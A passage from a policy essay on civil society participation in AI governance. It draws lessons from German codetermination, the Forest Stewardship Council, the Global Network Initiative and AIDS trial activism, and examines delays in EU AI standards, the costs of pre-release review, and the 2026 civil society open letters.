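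The investment result is the most surprising. Jäger and colleagues found no sign of two problems that the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted in 1979: that workers with a say in running companies would use up the assets, and that investors would stop supplying capital. Worker directors may have favoured investment because they wanted the company to last, but the researchers also consider whether managers and workers together built a bigger company at the shareholders' expense.

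The size of the effect is much less certain than some summaries suggest. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020) reported 40% to 50% more capital, based on an earlier version of the paper. In the final version, the estimates for total fixed assets are at least as large, but the margin of error includes zero. The four estimates per worker are statistically significant, but two of them only at a looser threshold than the usual 5%.

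#### Later studies and the companies that avoid the law

Studies in other countries have mostly found small effects too. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviewed the evidence on individual companies and found zero or slightly positive effects on workers and firms. It also found no effect on whole economies after major reforms, although such comparisons are too imprecise to detect a small one.

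In Finland, a 1991 law gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation but let each company negotiate the form. Wages rose slightly, and productivity rose more. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) suggests that sharing information may raise productivity even when workers gain little formal power. In France, a 2013 law made worker directors compulsory in large companies. *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) found that these directors had limited access to board committees and no significant effect on performance. Directors left off a committee may learn of a decision only after the committee has settled it.

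Shareholders seem to mind worker directors more when there are more of them. Jäger and colleagues found no sign that German companies had delayed incorporation to escape the one-third rule, though parliament had given them only a few weeks' notice of the change. But many bigger companies do avoid boards on which workers hold half the seats. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht*, a research institute at the Hans Böckler Foundation found that the share of companies with such a board, among those large enough to need one and not exempt, fell from just over 67% in 2019 to just under 57% in 2025. The institute says companies increasingly use legal means to avoid the requirement. It supports worker representation, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but a large company wouldn't bother to avoid the requirement if it thought worker directors made no difference.

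The German results should reassure AI investors who fear that a few outside directors would ruin a company. They are less encouraging for anyone who expects those directors to win a serious dispute with shareholders, because the shareholders can always outvote them. The 1994 study also covered mostly small companies, and it measured wages and investment, not whether workers prevented harm to other people.

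Employees may not want to prevent that harm if doing so threatens their jobs. Worker representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company sold cars with software that cheated emissions tests. They may not have known about the software, but the people breathing the exhaust had no representatives on the board, and the worker representatives had not been elected to look after those people.

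### The Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets rules for logging and for the treatment of workers and Indigenous peoples. Companies that follow the rules can put its label on wood and paper. Environmental groups, timber businesses and others founded the FSC in 1993, the year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a binding forest treaty.

FSC's members belong to an economic, a social or an environmental chamber. FSC gives each chamber a third of the votes in its General Assembly, which normally meets every three years, and divides each chamber's votes equally between the global North and South. Within each of the six resulting groups, organisations have 90% of the votes and individuals have 10%, as FSC explains on its American website. All the northern organisations in the economic chamber together therefore have

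*1/3 × 1/2 × 9/10 = 15%*

of the total vote, whether there are 20 of them or 200. A timber company can't increase its side's share by persuading its suppliers to join.

The board follows the same principle, with four of its 12 members elected from each chamber, according to FSC's *Global Governance & Staff*.

#### Everyone can block

Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* explains that a motion is supposed to pass only if all three chambers agree. Like other blocking powers, this favours the status quo, because the environmental chamber can veto weaker rules and the economic chamber can veto stronger ones. Earthsight, a British non-profit that investigates environmental crime, complains that the timber industry organises to veto the most important changes.

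Earthsight also objects to a change that did pass, at the 2022 assembly in Bali. FSC had refused to certify most plantations on land where companies had cleared natural forest after November 1994. The assembly moved that date to the end of 2020, on condition that companies repair the damage they had done in between. Earthsight regarded this as a cynical reversal of one of FSC's most sacred rules. But the environmental chamber could have blocked the change, so many of its members must have thought that restoring some forest justified the concession. A veto lets environmental groups bargain, and they will sometimes disagree about whether they got enough in return.

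#### Did it help the forests?

The evidence on FSC certification of forests is mixed. In 2015, Daniela Miteva and colleagues found that certification reduced deforestation in Indonesian logging areas by about five percentage points and also reduced air pollution. In a 2018 study of Mexico, Allen Blackman and colleagues found no detectable effect on deforestation. The results may differ because of how companies managed the forests before certification, since a company that already meets the rules has little to change.

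The evidence on wildlife is stronger. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Joeri Zwerts and colleagues used camera traps to compare seven certified with seven uncertified logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of the Congo. Cameras in the certified areas recorded mammals 1.5 times as often, and those heavier than 100 kilograms, such as elephants, 2.7 times as often. FSC's rules on closing old logging roads and controlling hunting probably helped. But companies choose whether to seek certification, so the certified ones may have differed in other ways.

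None of these studies isolates the effect of the voting system. They show what can happen in forests certified under rules that environmental groups helped write, but a scheme run by governments or by companies alone might have produced similar rules.

Some environmental groups have left FSC. FERN, which campaigns on European forest policy, left in 2011 over FSC's plans to get involved in carbon markets. Greenpeace International, a founding member, let its membership lapse in 2018 because it thought FSC applied its rules inconsistently and often failed to protect forests in countries with weak governance. Some national Greenpeace offices stayed, and so did WWF.

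Greenpeace complained largely about enforcement, which equal votes on the rules don't guarantee. Timber companies choose and pay the firms that inspect them, so a strict inspector may lose customers. AI companies may choose and pay their auditors too. If so, giving civil society a third of the votes on an AI standard would not remove the auditors' incentive to be lenient unless those votes also covered the choice of auditor.

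### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) deals with technology companies, so its experience may be the most relevant to AI. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Yahoo had earlier given the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao. GNI's members agree on principles for responding when a government demands users' data or tells a company to remove content.

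Companies hold half of the seats on GNI's board, and human rights groups, academics and investors share the other half. The board also has an independent chair. The human rights groups can't outvote the companies even with every academic and investor on their side, but the companies can't claim the board's support if all the others object.

The board also judges whether each company has kept its commitments, which advisory councils usually don't do. Every few years, an outside assessor examines a company's policies and a sample of the government demands it has received. The company picks the assessor from a GNI-approved list. Board members then read the assessment, question the company, and decide whether it is making a good-faith effort to follow the principles and is improving over time.

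This gives human rights groups access to information that companies would not publish, including how they handled particular demands. But a company can pass the "good faith" test even after making serious mistakes. The public gets only a summary of the assessments. Companies can also withhold information from the assessor if the law requires secrecy or if disclosure would reveal legal advice or trade secrets.

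#### Why the Electronic Frontier Foundation left

Legal secrecy became a much bigger problem in June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had belonged to GNI since its early days, resigned that October. It said it could no longer sign joint statements when the companies were not free to tell it how surveillance had affected the security of their products. It also doubted that any assessment, however independent, could uncover compromises a government had ordered a company to hide.

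EFF did not accuse the companies of wanting to hide this, and it acknowledged that GNI had called for more transparency. Other human rights groups stayed, and could reasonably argue that they would learn even less from outside. In January 2014, GNI announced that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had all passed their first full assessments, a judgment that may have been correct given the information board members were allowed to see.

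An outside member of an AI company's safety committee could face the same difficulty. Developers already share models with government agencies and discuss security weaknesses with them, and some of that work will be classified. A member might approve a report that looks complete without knowing what it leaves out. Companies could reduce this risk by telling members, if allowed, when the law has prevented disclosure, and by letting members say publicly that they could not reach a conclusion.

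### AIDS activists in American drug trials

In the late 1980s, joining a clinical trial was often the only way for an American with AIDS to get a promising new drug. But many trials gave some participants a placebo, and many excluded people who were taking other medicines, even ones that prevented deadly infections. They also enrolled few women, people of colour or people who injected drugs. In the trial that led to the approval of AZT, the first AIDS drug, 19 people on the placebo died, compared with one on AZT. Regulators concluded that AZT worked, at least for a while, but patients also saw how dangerous it could be to receive the placebo.

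The activist group ACT UP, founded in New York in 1987, became famous for its protests. In October 1988 more than a thousand people demonstrated at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Other members read medical journals and took detailed proposals to officials. In 1989 Anthony Fauci, who directed much of the government's AIDS research, endorsed one of their main ideas, wider access to drugs that were still in trials. In May 1990 activists demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health. Around the same time, they began to get seats on the committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the government's main AIDS research network, and became full voting members.

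#### How they became experts

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes several ways activists made researchers take them seriously. The activists learned the language of virology and statistics. They also spoke for patients, whom the researchers needed to enrol in trials and take their pills as instructed.

The activists then combined ethical arguments with scientific ones. A desperate patient might share pills with a friend in the placebo group or secretly take another drug, either of which would spoil the data. Treating participants better could therefore make the results more reliable. Activists also joined an existing debate among researchers about whether to test drugs on carefully selected patients or on the more varied people doctors would eventually treat. They backed the researchers who wanted more varied participants, which gave them allies with professional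 standing.

Trials began to admit a wider range of people and let participants take medicines to prevent infections. Under a policy called "parallel track", people who could not join a trial could get the drug while the trial continued. More than 20,000 people received the drug ddI through an early version of this policy. In 1992 the FDA formalised a quicker route to approval, based on early signs that a drug was working, such as the number of immune cells in a patient's blood.

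Activists were only partly responsible for these changes. Drug companies and politicians who disliked regulation also wanted faster approval, so the activists had powerful allies, as campaigners did when they got the risk of discrimination put back into the EU's code of practice. Some of the AIDS activists' changes to trial design are clearer evidence of their influence, because few politicians cared which other medicines trial participants could take.

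#### What they lost

Quick access to drugs meant less evidence that they worked. In 1993 the Concorde trial, which followed 1,749 symptom-free people with HIV in Britain, Ireland and France, reported that taking AZT early did not help them live longer. After three years, 92% of those who had started immediately were still alive, compared with 94% of those who had waited. AZT had raised their immune cell counts, so the counts were a poor guide to survival. Some activists concluded that they had asked for too little evidence. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, infuriated other activists by urging the FDA to require a larger trial before approving a new kind of AIDS drug.

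The disagreement was part of a wider change that Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). As some activists became experts, they grew closer to the scientists and further from other activists, who had less time or education to learn the science. These activist experts were mostly white, middle-class men, while many women and people of colour in the movement had different priorities. Some members wanted to suspend all meetings with officials.

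An activist who asks for a bigger trial after seeing the Concorde results may just have learned something, so it would be unfair to say that the scientists had simply won the activists over. But people who weren't in the meetings can't easily tell which happened, and an AI safety group whose members spend years on a company's committee will face the same suspicion.

The comparison with AI has another weakness. AIDS researchers and activists both wanted drugs that worked, and the researchers could not run a trial without patients. An AI company and someone who loses work to its model may not share a goal, and the company can release the model without that person's help.

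### A verdict on 40 initiatives

FSC and GNI are multi-stakeholder initiatives, voluntary schemes that companies and civil society govern together. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School, reviewed 40 of them in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), drawing on a decade of research into whether they protected human rights. It chose initiatives that had a shared governing body, set international standards affecting human rights, and had some way to check compliance, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure. It examined their rules and procedures and evidence of how they worked in practice.

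It concluded that the "grand experiment has failed". The initiatives could help companies and other groups learn from one another and build trust, but they "should not be relied upon for the protection of human rights", a conclusion quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* (2020). Companies kept too much control, and most initiatives gave the people they were supposed to protect no place on the governing body. The initiatives' monitoring often missed abuses, and victims seldom got any remedy.

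Others thought this went too far. In a published reply, the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic asked whether it was time to bury multi-stakeholder initiatives and answered "not so fast". Caution is warranted because the review could not compare each company with a similar one that had stayed outside, as Jäger and colleagues did in Germany. An initiative that fails to stop most abuses may also still prevent some, and in a country with weak courts the alternative may be no protection.

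The critics and defenders may not disagree much in practice. An initiative can be useful for agreeing on how to test a product and still be a poor place for an injured person to seek compensation. The danger comes when a government treats a company's membership as a reason not to regulate it. This is a current concern because the White House has asked AI companies to agree on standards among themselves.

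MSI Integrity still believed in participation, and decided to promote businesses that put workers and communities at the centre of their governance. This approach is closer to the outside board seats discussed earlier than to another voluntary scheme, though the German evidence suggests a minority of seats might not change much.

### Where outsiders had influence

| Outsiders | Formal power | What did the other side need from them? |
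|---|---|---|
| German worker directors | A third or half of the board, but no power to block | Cooperation at work |
| FSC's environmental chamber | A third of the votes and a veto | A label that customers would trust |
| Human rights groups in GNI | Part of the non-company half of the board | Credibility on human rights |
| AIDS activists | Votes on research committees | Patients willing to join trials and follow the rules |

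The AIDS activists brought about the most change, though they had no veto. Their votes had influence because patients could stay away from a badly designed trial and officials wanted to avoid more protests. Environmental groups had similar leverage at FSC because big retailers, which had also been the target of protests, wanted a label that campaigners would endorse. GNI could offer companies credibility, but EFF's departure did not force any member company to change.

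Outsiders' influence also depended on joining before the important choices were made. AIDS activists helped design trials, and FSC's environmental members could vote on what a certificate required. But French worker directors were often not on the committees where boards do much of their detailed work.

In both successful cases, outsiders had a source of influence that the other side didn't control. ACT UP could keep protesting while its members sat on committees, and environmental groups at FSC had their own supporters and money. Both were free to leave, so their decision to stay suggested that they found the process worthwhile. German worker directors are protected in a different way, since employees elect them and shareholders can't dismiss them. The law that protects them is hard to repeal, though a growing number of companies have found ways around it.

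AI companies need less from affected communities than AIDS researchers needed from patients. But they need customers, so a civil society group that can influence large public buyers has something to bargain with before it accepts a seat.

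## Does participation slow deployment, and when is the delay worth it?

People who worry that civil society participation would cause delays may mean any of three things. A committee may take longer to write a standard, a company may hold back a finished product while outsiders review it, or the whole industry may take longer to develop more powerful AI. Each delay affects different people, and one can happen without the others. Europe's AI standards were more than a year late, but companies kept releasing products in the meantime. A company can also hold back one model for a month without slowing its research.

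### How Europe tried to speed up its AI standards

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission amended the request in June 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new deadline as August 2025, but Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials by the committee writing the standards, gives August 2026. Either way, the standards were going to arrive too late to be much help, because companies' duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 and the committee expected to deliver its first standards in the second half of that year.

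For the AI standards, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC made two changes between 14 and 16 October 2025 to the usual sequence of consensus drafting, public enquiry, revision and formal vote. CEN-CENELEC set out both changes in a public statement.

1. The boards asked the AI committee, JTC 21, to form a small drafting group of experts who were already active in the work. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments".

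2. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version, which JTC 21 would begin preparing as soon as the first was out.

The second change matters more to civil society. Suppose a disability organisation notices during the enquiry that a draft test for bias would miss most disabled applicants. Under the normal procedure, the working group could correct the test before the final vote. On the fast track, the organisation has to persuade enough national bodies to reject the whole draft. If it can't, companies that use the faulty test will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers until a new version replaces it.

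#### The protest and the reply

*European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described the decision as unprecedented and reported strong opposition from the specialists writing the standards. A day later, the leaders of several of the AI standards asked CEN and CENELEC to bring back the consensus process, arguing that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). *Speed vs Safety* (CMS, 2025) notes that the fast-tracked drafts deal with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. A small group of engineers might easily agree with one another on these subjects and still leave out other people's concerns.

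CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the boards had consulted the Annex III organisations, which represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms. The working groups would still see each draft, and the enquiry would stay open to everyone. JTC 21's chair also worked with the project leaders to plan how to carry out the decision while taking the experts' concerns into account, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

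This is a reasonable defence of the drafting group, since a few people can usually tidy up a text faster than a few dozen, but it does little to justify holding back the comments. An open enquiry gives outsiders little influence if nobody will act on their comments until after publication.

### Did participation make the standards late?

Participation took up some of the time. In its presentation, the committee's secretariat said that building consensus and including different stakeholders' views is crucial to quality "but does take time", and that many of the experts who had joined were new to writing standards. According to ETUC's December newsletter, the group working on risk management had to deal with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft.

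But most of the members Corporate Europe Observatory identified came from corporations and consultancies, not civil society. Companies new to standard-setting also need time to learn the procedure. Nothing in the public record connects the 400 requests to campaigners.

Several other causes had little to do with civil society:

- **Technical difficulty.** The Commission's representatives told the committee in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The secretariat also pointed out that these standards were the first of their kind.
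- **Faulty drafts.** When the European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the original deadline, it found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Later that year it asked for so many improvements to the cybersecurity draft that the authors had to rewrite it.
- **The timing of the request.** The Commission asked for the standards 14 months before the EU published the AI Act, so the experts began work without the final text of the law. It then amended the request after the first deadline had passed.
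- **A dispute over an industry-backed text.** The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 held up the quality management standard for more than a year.

The Commission has some incentive to blame the experts instead of its own timetable, as does the secretariat to blame complexity. Even so, they agree that the work was technically hard, and the Commission's reviews are consistent with that. Nobody seems to have estimated how many months each cause added to the delay.

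The one finished standard, EN 18286, gives some idea of how much time public comment takes. It would have been late even without public comment. The working group agreed on its draft on 14 October 2025, the public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026. The enquiry took about three of the 41 months between the Commission's request and the standard's legal effect. Dealing with the comments took some more time, but the Commission's final steps also took three months after CEN and CENELEC had adopted the text.

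### What had appeared by the end of 2026?

EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the AI Act when European Parliament Research updated its timeline on 21 October 2026. The others were in development, which can mean anything from a rough draft to a nearly finished text. The planned dates come from ETUC's newsletters.

| Subject | Plan in late 2025 | Position on 21 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
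| Quality management (EN 18286) | Close the enquiry on 22 January 2026 | Applicable since 14 October |
| Risk management | Finish the draft by mid-December 2025 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Start the enquiry on 23 January 2026 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | Start the enquiry on 11 February 2026 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | Start the enquiry by February 2026 | In development |
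| Cybersecurity | Rewrite the draft by Christmas and deal with comments by the end of January | In development |
| Datasets, and bias | Complete working drafts by early 2026 | In development |

A year after the boards created the fast track, it had produced no standard with legal effect. EN 18286 went through the formal vote that the boards had been willing to skip. The drafts might have been even later without the new drafting group, but a shorter procedure can't help much while the text isn't good enough.

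Companies could still sell AI while the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until standards and other support tools were available. In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament instead adopted a law with fixed dates. Rules for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement were due in August 2026 and now begin on 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate begin on 2 August 2028.

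A job applicant rejected by a biased tool will therefore wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, and the tool's maker will be free of the new duties for that time. Some cautious buyers may have delayed purchases until they knew the rules, but slow standard-setting mostly delayed protection rather than deployment. Civil society therefore has at least as much reason as industry to want standards written quickly, and a company that dislikes a coming rule may benefit from a long argument about it.

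The Act's rules also didn't have to wait for the standards. Companies can comply with the Act without a harmonised standard, although proving it is harder. The Commission could have written its own common specifications, and academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* urged it to do so through a more open, participatory process. The Commission preferred to consider guidance as a stopgap. Writing specifications would also have taken time and required many of the same scarce experts.

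### When is it worth holding back one product?

Reviewing a product before release can delay deployment directly. Suppose a company has a finished model that it could start selling tomorrow. In this illustration, with invented figures, each week of delay costs $10 million and a serious failure would cost $2 billion. An outside review pays if

*reduction in the chance of harm × cost of the harm > weeks added × weekly cost of delay*.

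If each week of delay costs $10 million and the harm would cost $2 billion, a four-week review is worth its $40 million cost if it cuts the chance of harm by more than 2 percentage points, for example from 5% to less than 3%. If the reviewers work alongside the company's own testers and add only one week, the review has to cut the chance of harm by more than 0.5 percentage points.

The table shows how many percentage points a review has to take off the chance of harm to break even.

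| Weeks added | Harm of $200 million | Harm of $2 billion | Harm of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 26 | Never pays | 13 | 1.3 |

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how long it takes and how much harm the product could do. A one-week review of a model that could cause a catastrophe is worthwhile even if it helps only slightly, but a six-month review of a product that can do only moderate damage is a waste of money whatever the reviewers find.

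The benefit of an outside review is the risk reduction it adds to the company's own testing, which depends partly on what the company does with the findings. Suppose the chance of harm is 5% and the reviewers would find the cause half the time. If the company fixes everything they find, the chance falls by 2.5 percentage points, enough to justify the four-week review. Fixing only half would lower it by 1.25 points, which isn't enough. Advice that a company can ignore may take just as long as a binding decision and prevent less harm.

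Binding decisions add further delay when reviewers make mistakes. If outsiders with a veto wrongly hold back one release in five for another ten weeks, they delay the average release by two more weeks. That costs another $20 million, so the review has to prevent another percentage point of harm to justify the delay.

#### Who pays for the delay and who pays for the harm?

The calculation adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. The company loses most of the $40 million, while much of the $2 billion falls on other people. If the company expects to pay only $200 million of the damage, a four-week review makes financial sense for it only if the review lowers the chance of harm by more than 20 percentage points. It would reject many reviews that are worthwhile for society. Making companies pay for more of the damage would narrow the gap between their interests and society's,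 and so would giving a vote to the people who might be harmed. Outsiders who lose nothing from a delay have the opposite bias and may ask for too much of it.

Users also lose from a delay. If they would have gained $15 million a week from the product, the total cost of a four-week delay rises to $100 million, and the review has to cut the chance of harm by more than 5 percentage points to be worthwhile. The loss to users is serious when they have no good alternative, which is why AIDS activists fought for faster access to experimental drugs. It is smaller for people waiting for a slightly better chatbot, because they can keep using the old one.

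The company's loss from a delay can also be larger than society's. Some customers will buy a month later. Others will buy a competitor's product, which hurts the company but may serve them nearly as well.

No one can reliably tell a 5% chance of harm from a 3% chance before anyone has used a model. The calculation is still useful for working out what someone would have to believe to support or oppose a review. It is less useful for deciding what is fair, because it treats a loss of $1 each for two billion people the same as a $2 billion loss that ruins several thousand families, and any dollar figure for a death is controversial.

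Whether a company can undo the harm matters too. It can switch off a faulty chatbot feature within hours, so releasing the feature to a few users and watching closely may be better than a long review. But it can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so in that case the review has to come first.

### Would participation cost America its lead?

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes reviewing models before release. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, he argues that the United States could lose its lead in AI if a release is delayed "even by a month". He wants companies to give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff while training continues. This would save time because officials could start work before the model was finished. But the proposal offers nothing to people outside government, and Pielemeier and colleagues found no reference to external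 audits in Meta's position.

Delaying one company's release by a month would end the country's lead only if the lead were very short, or if that company were well ahead of every other American developer. A late release also doesn't necessarily hold up the next model, since the company can keep using the unreleased one in its own research. Zuckerberg's argument is more convincing if every American company has to wait a month for every release and foreign competitors don't. Customers and software developers might then get used to foreign models, and the lost revenue would leave American companies less money for research.

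Anthropic has tried slowing development itself, rather than deployment, on a small scale. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

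The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is presumably so small because competitors carry on and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues. The figure comes from a model of AI progress, so it could be well off, but it suggests that one careful company can do little to slow the field and that pausing for a few weeks would not transform the race.

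Civil society had no vote on either of Anthropic's decisions, but the 14-day wait would be a good time for outsiders to review a new model's safety tests. They could report their findings before the company used the model to speed up its research, and the review would not lengthen a wait that Anthropic has already accepted.

A slowdown across the industry would need the companies to act together or a government to make them. The companies disagree about this in their proposals, and Pielemeier and colleagues call it the most consequential disagreement. Anthropic wants a new agency that can block a dangerous release, and a global standards body that can pause or slow releases. OpenAI wants a stronger government testing centre but doesn't say whether it should be able to stop a model. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a regulator should license both the deployment of advanced models and the data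 centres that train them.

Acting together is legally risky for the companies, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Austin reports that the companies have called this the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. The White House Accord appears to allow them to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. But a few weeks before it was signed, President Trump threatened them with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI down. Austin suspects that the administration will tolerate joint standards and reserve the threat of prosecution for any slowdown it dislikes. If so, civil society members on a joint standards body could argue more safely for stricter tests than for a pause.

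#### What Americans say about speed

Most Americans say they would accept slower progress. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86% backed independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Austin also cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place, and 57% wanted federal regulation immediately. Gallup also found that people preferred to keep rules on safety and security even if development slowed.

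*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) makes it harder to dismiss these answers as ignorance of the competition with China. It reports a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten the rapid one.

The polls are weaker evidence for any particular delay. Respondents did not have to say whether they would accept a delay of a week or five years, or what they would give up for it. The *Wall Street Journal* question combined AI development with data centres, which people may oppose because of their electricity bills. The 86% figure gives politicians good reason to ignore the claim that the public wants speed above all. But "independent" need not mean civil society, so the figure doesn't show support for giving campaigners a veto.

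### Ways to save time without shutting people out

Much of the delay in a review comes from how it is organised. The organisers may have to find members, negotiate confidentiality agreements and wait for documents before anyone examines the product. Five arrangements can shorten the process, though each can also weaken the outsiders' position.

| Arrangement | How it saves time | How it can go wrong |
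|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | Members have already had training and security checks | They grow too close to the company |
| Fixed deadline | Nobody can stall indefinitely | The company sends the documents late |
| Early drafts | Outsiders raise problems while changes are cheap | The final version differs from the one they saw |
| Provisional rule with a review date | A usable rule takes effect sooner | The review never happens |
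| Emergency exception | Urgent fixes don't wait for a meeting | Managers call everything urgent |

#### Standing panels and deadlines

A standing panel would do the most to shorten the four-week review in the illustration to one week. Its members could agree on the test plan before testing began, read results as they came in and keep the last week for open questions. JTC 21's experience shows the drawback of starting with people who are new to the work. The French standards body, AFNOR, is now preparing training materials for the committee's current and future members, but these would have been more useful in 2023.

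Deadlines work only if something happens when people miss them. The EU's first deadline for the standards passed, and the Commission set another. JTC 21 now strictly limits the time for settling comments, which should stop a few people from prolonging an argument. For a product review, the main choice is whether the release goes ahead or waits if the panel hasn't finished in time. Letting it go ahead rewards the company for delivering a huge file on the last day, while making it wait rewards the outsiders for being slow. A fair rule would start the time limit when the panel has the complete file, let the release go ahead if the panel misses its deadline, and allow one short extension for a stated reason.

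#### Early drafts

Early drafts help both companies and civil society groups. JTC 21 planned a short technical report to tell companies what the unfinished standards would cover. According to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the report would contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, so the committee could produce it quickly. Civil society groups could use it to decide which standards to spend their limited time on. The Commission has also agreed to assess each requested standard before the public enquiry. This adds a step, but it should prevent people from spending months commenting on a text that the Commission would reject.

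An early look at an AI model is less reliable because the company may retrain the model or change its safeguards afterward. Even outsiders who have followed the work for months need some time with the version the company will release.

#### Provisional rules

The October 2025 fast track in effect makes the rules provisional, since it defers comments to the next version. CEN-CENELEC said that JTC 21 would begin that version immediately after publication but gave no date for finishing it. A firm date would have made the promise to address the comments more credible. Better still, the standard could lose its legal effect after, say, 18 months unless the committee had answered them. Companies would dislike this because they might have to change their procedures twice, and CMS was already advising its clients to expect late changes. But that burden seems reasonable for a test of bias in hiring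 when the standard has skipped a vote.

CEN has since planned a better shortcut for European standards in general. From early 2027, according to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, it will publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry only if the experts have considered all the comments and the committee has agreed on no technical changes. Translators will also work during the enquiry and the vote. The rule saves a vote when there is nothing new to vote on, and commenters still get an answer before publication. If the boards had adopted this rule in 2025, the AI experts would have had much less to protest about.

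#### Emergency exceptions

A company that needs to stop criminals from using its model to break into hospitals can't wait even a week for civil society groups to take part in the decision. But this exception should cover only changes that add protection. A company may be in a hurry to remove a safeguard, or to release a model early because a competitor has just released one, but the delay doesn't put users in danger.

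The panel should also be able to end an emergency measure that has lasted too long or harmed people the company overlooked. For example, a filter that blocks hackers might also block a hospital's security staff, who may be the first to notice the problem.

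## Who can speak for the public, and can they stay independent?

No advocacy group speaks for the whole public. Advocacy groups answer to their members, donors or boards, and two groups may want opposite things. An AI company asked to give campaigners a vote can therefore object that nobody elected them. It can also argue that small groups lack the time and skill to use a vote well, that their funders may control them, and that they might leak dangerous information. Some campaigners don't want a vote, because they would share the blame for decisions they would rather criticize.

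### What the open letters of 2026 disagreed about

Several coalitions published open letters on AI in the autumn of 2026. On 16 September, 20 American organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wanted binding safety standards set by the government, not the companies, and compulsory independent audits. They also asked Congress to leave states free to pass stricter laws.

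Two weeks later, a larger coalition called for an immediate worldwide moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. It included more than 60 civil society organisations and experts (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the statement, which sets five conditions for lifting the moratorium: independent certification of models, disclosure of safety information, legal duties to prevent harm, a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, and strict limits in fields such as health and finance.

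In October a third group signed *Centering human rights in AI governance*, a letter from MAP-AI, a project on participation in AI governance. Most of the 84 signatories came from the "Global Majority", meaning Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West. They wanted governments to base AI rules on international human rights law and not to use urgency as an excuse for excluding people. They preferred several connected initiatives to a comprehensive treaty with one global regulator, whereas the moratorium's supporters wanted governments to start negotiating a binding international agreement.

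Suppose each coalition had one representative on a company's release committee, and a model had passed a rigorous independent audit. The moratorium's representative would have to vote against release, because one audit would not meet the five conditions. The American coalition's representative could vote for it. MAP-AI's representative might first ask whether the testers had looked for discrimination and how the company treated the workers who labelled its data. If it took three votes to block the release, these three would probably not block it.

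Campaigners have also disagreed about which dangers are real. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* criticizes "fear-mongering over science fiction risks that will never materialize" while AI-powered surveillance violates people's rights. The American coalition told senators that advanced AI poses catastrophic and plausibly existential risks. But some groups now take both kinds seriously. The moratorium's supporters cited fraud and lost jobs alongside a possible threat to humanity. Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance, said in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people should distrust AI executives but believe them about the danger.

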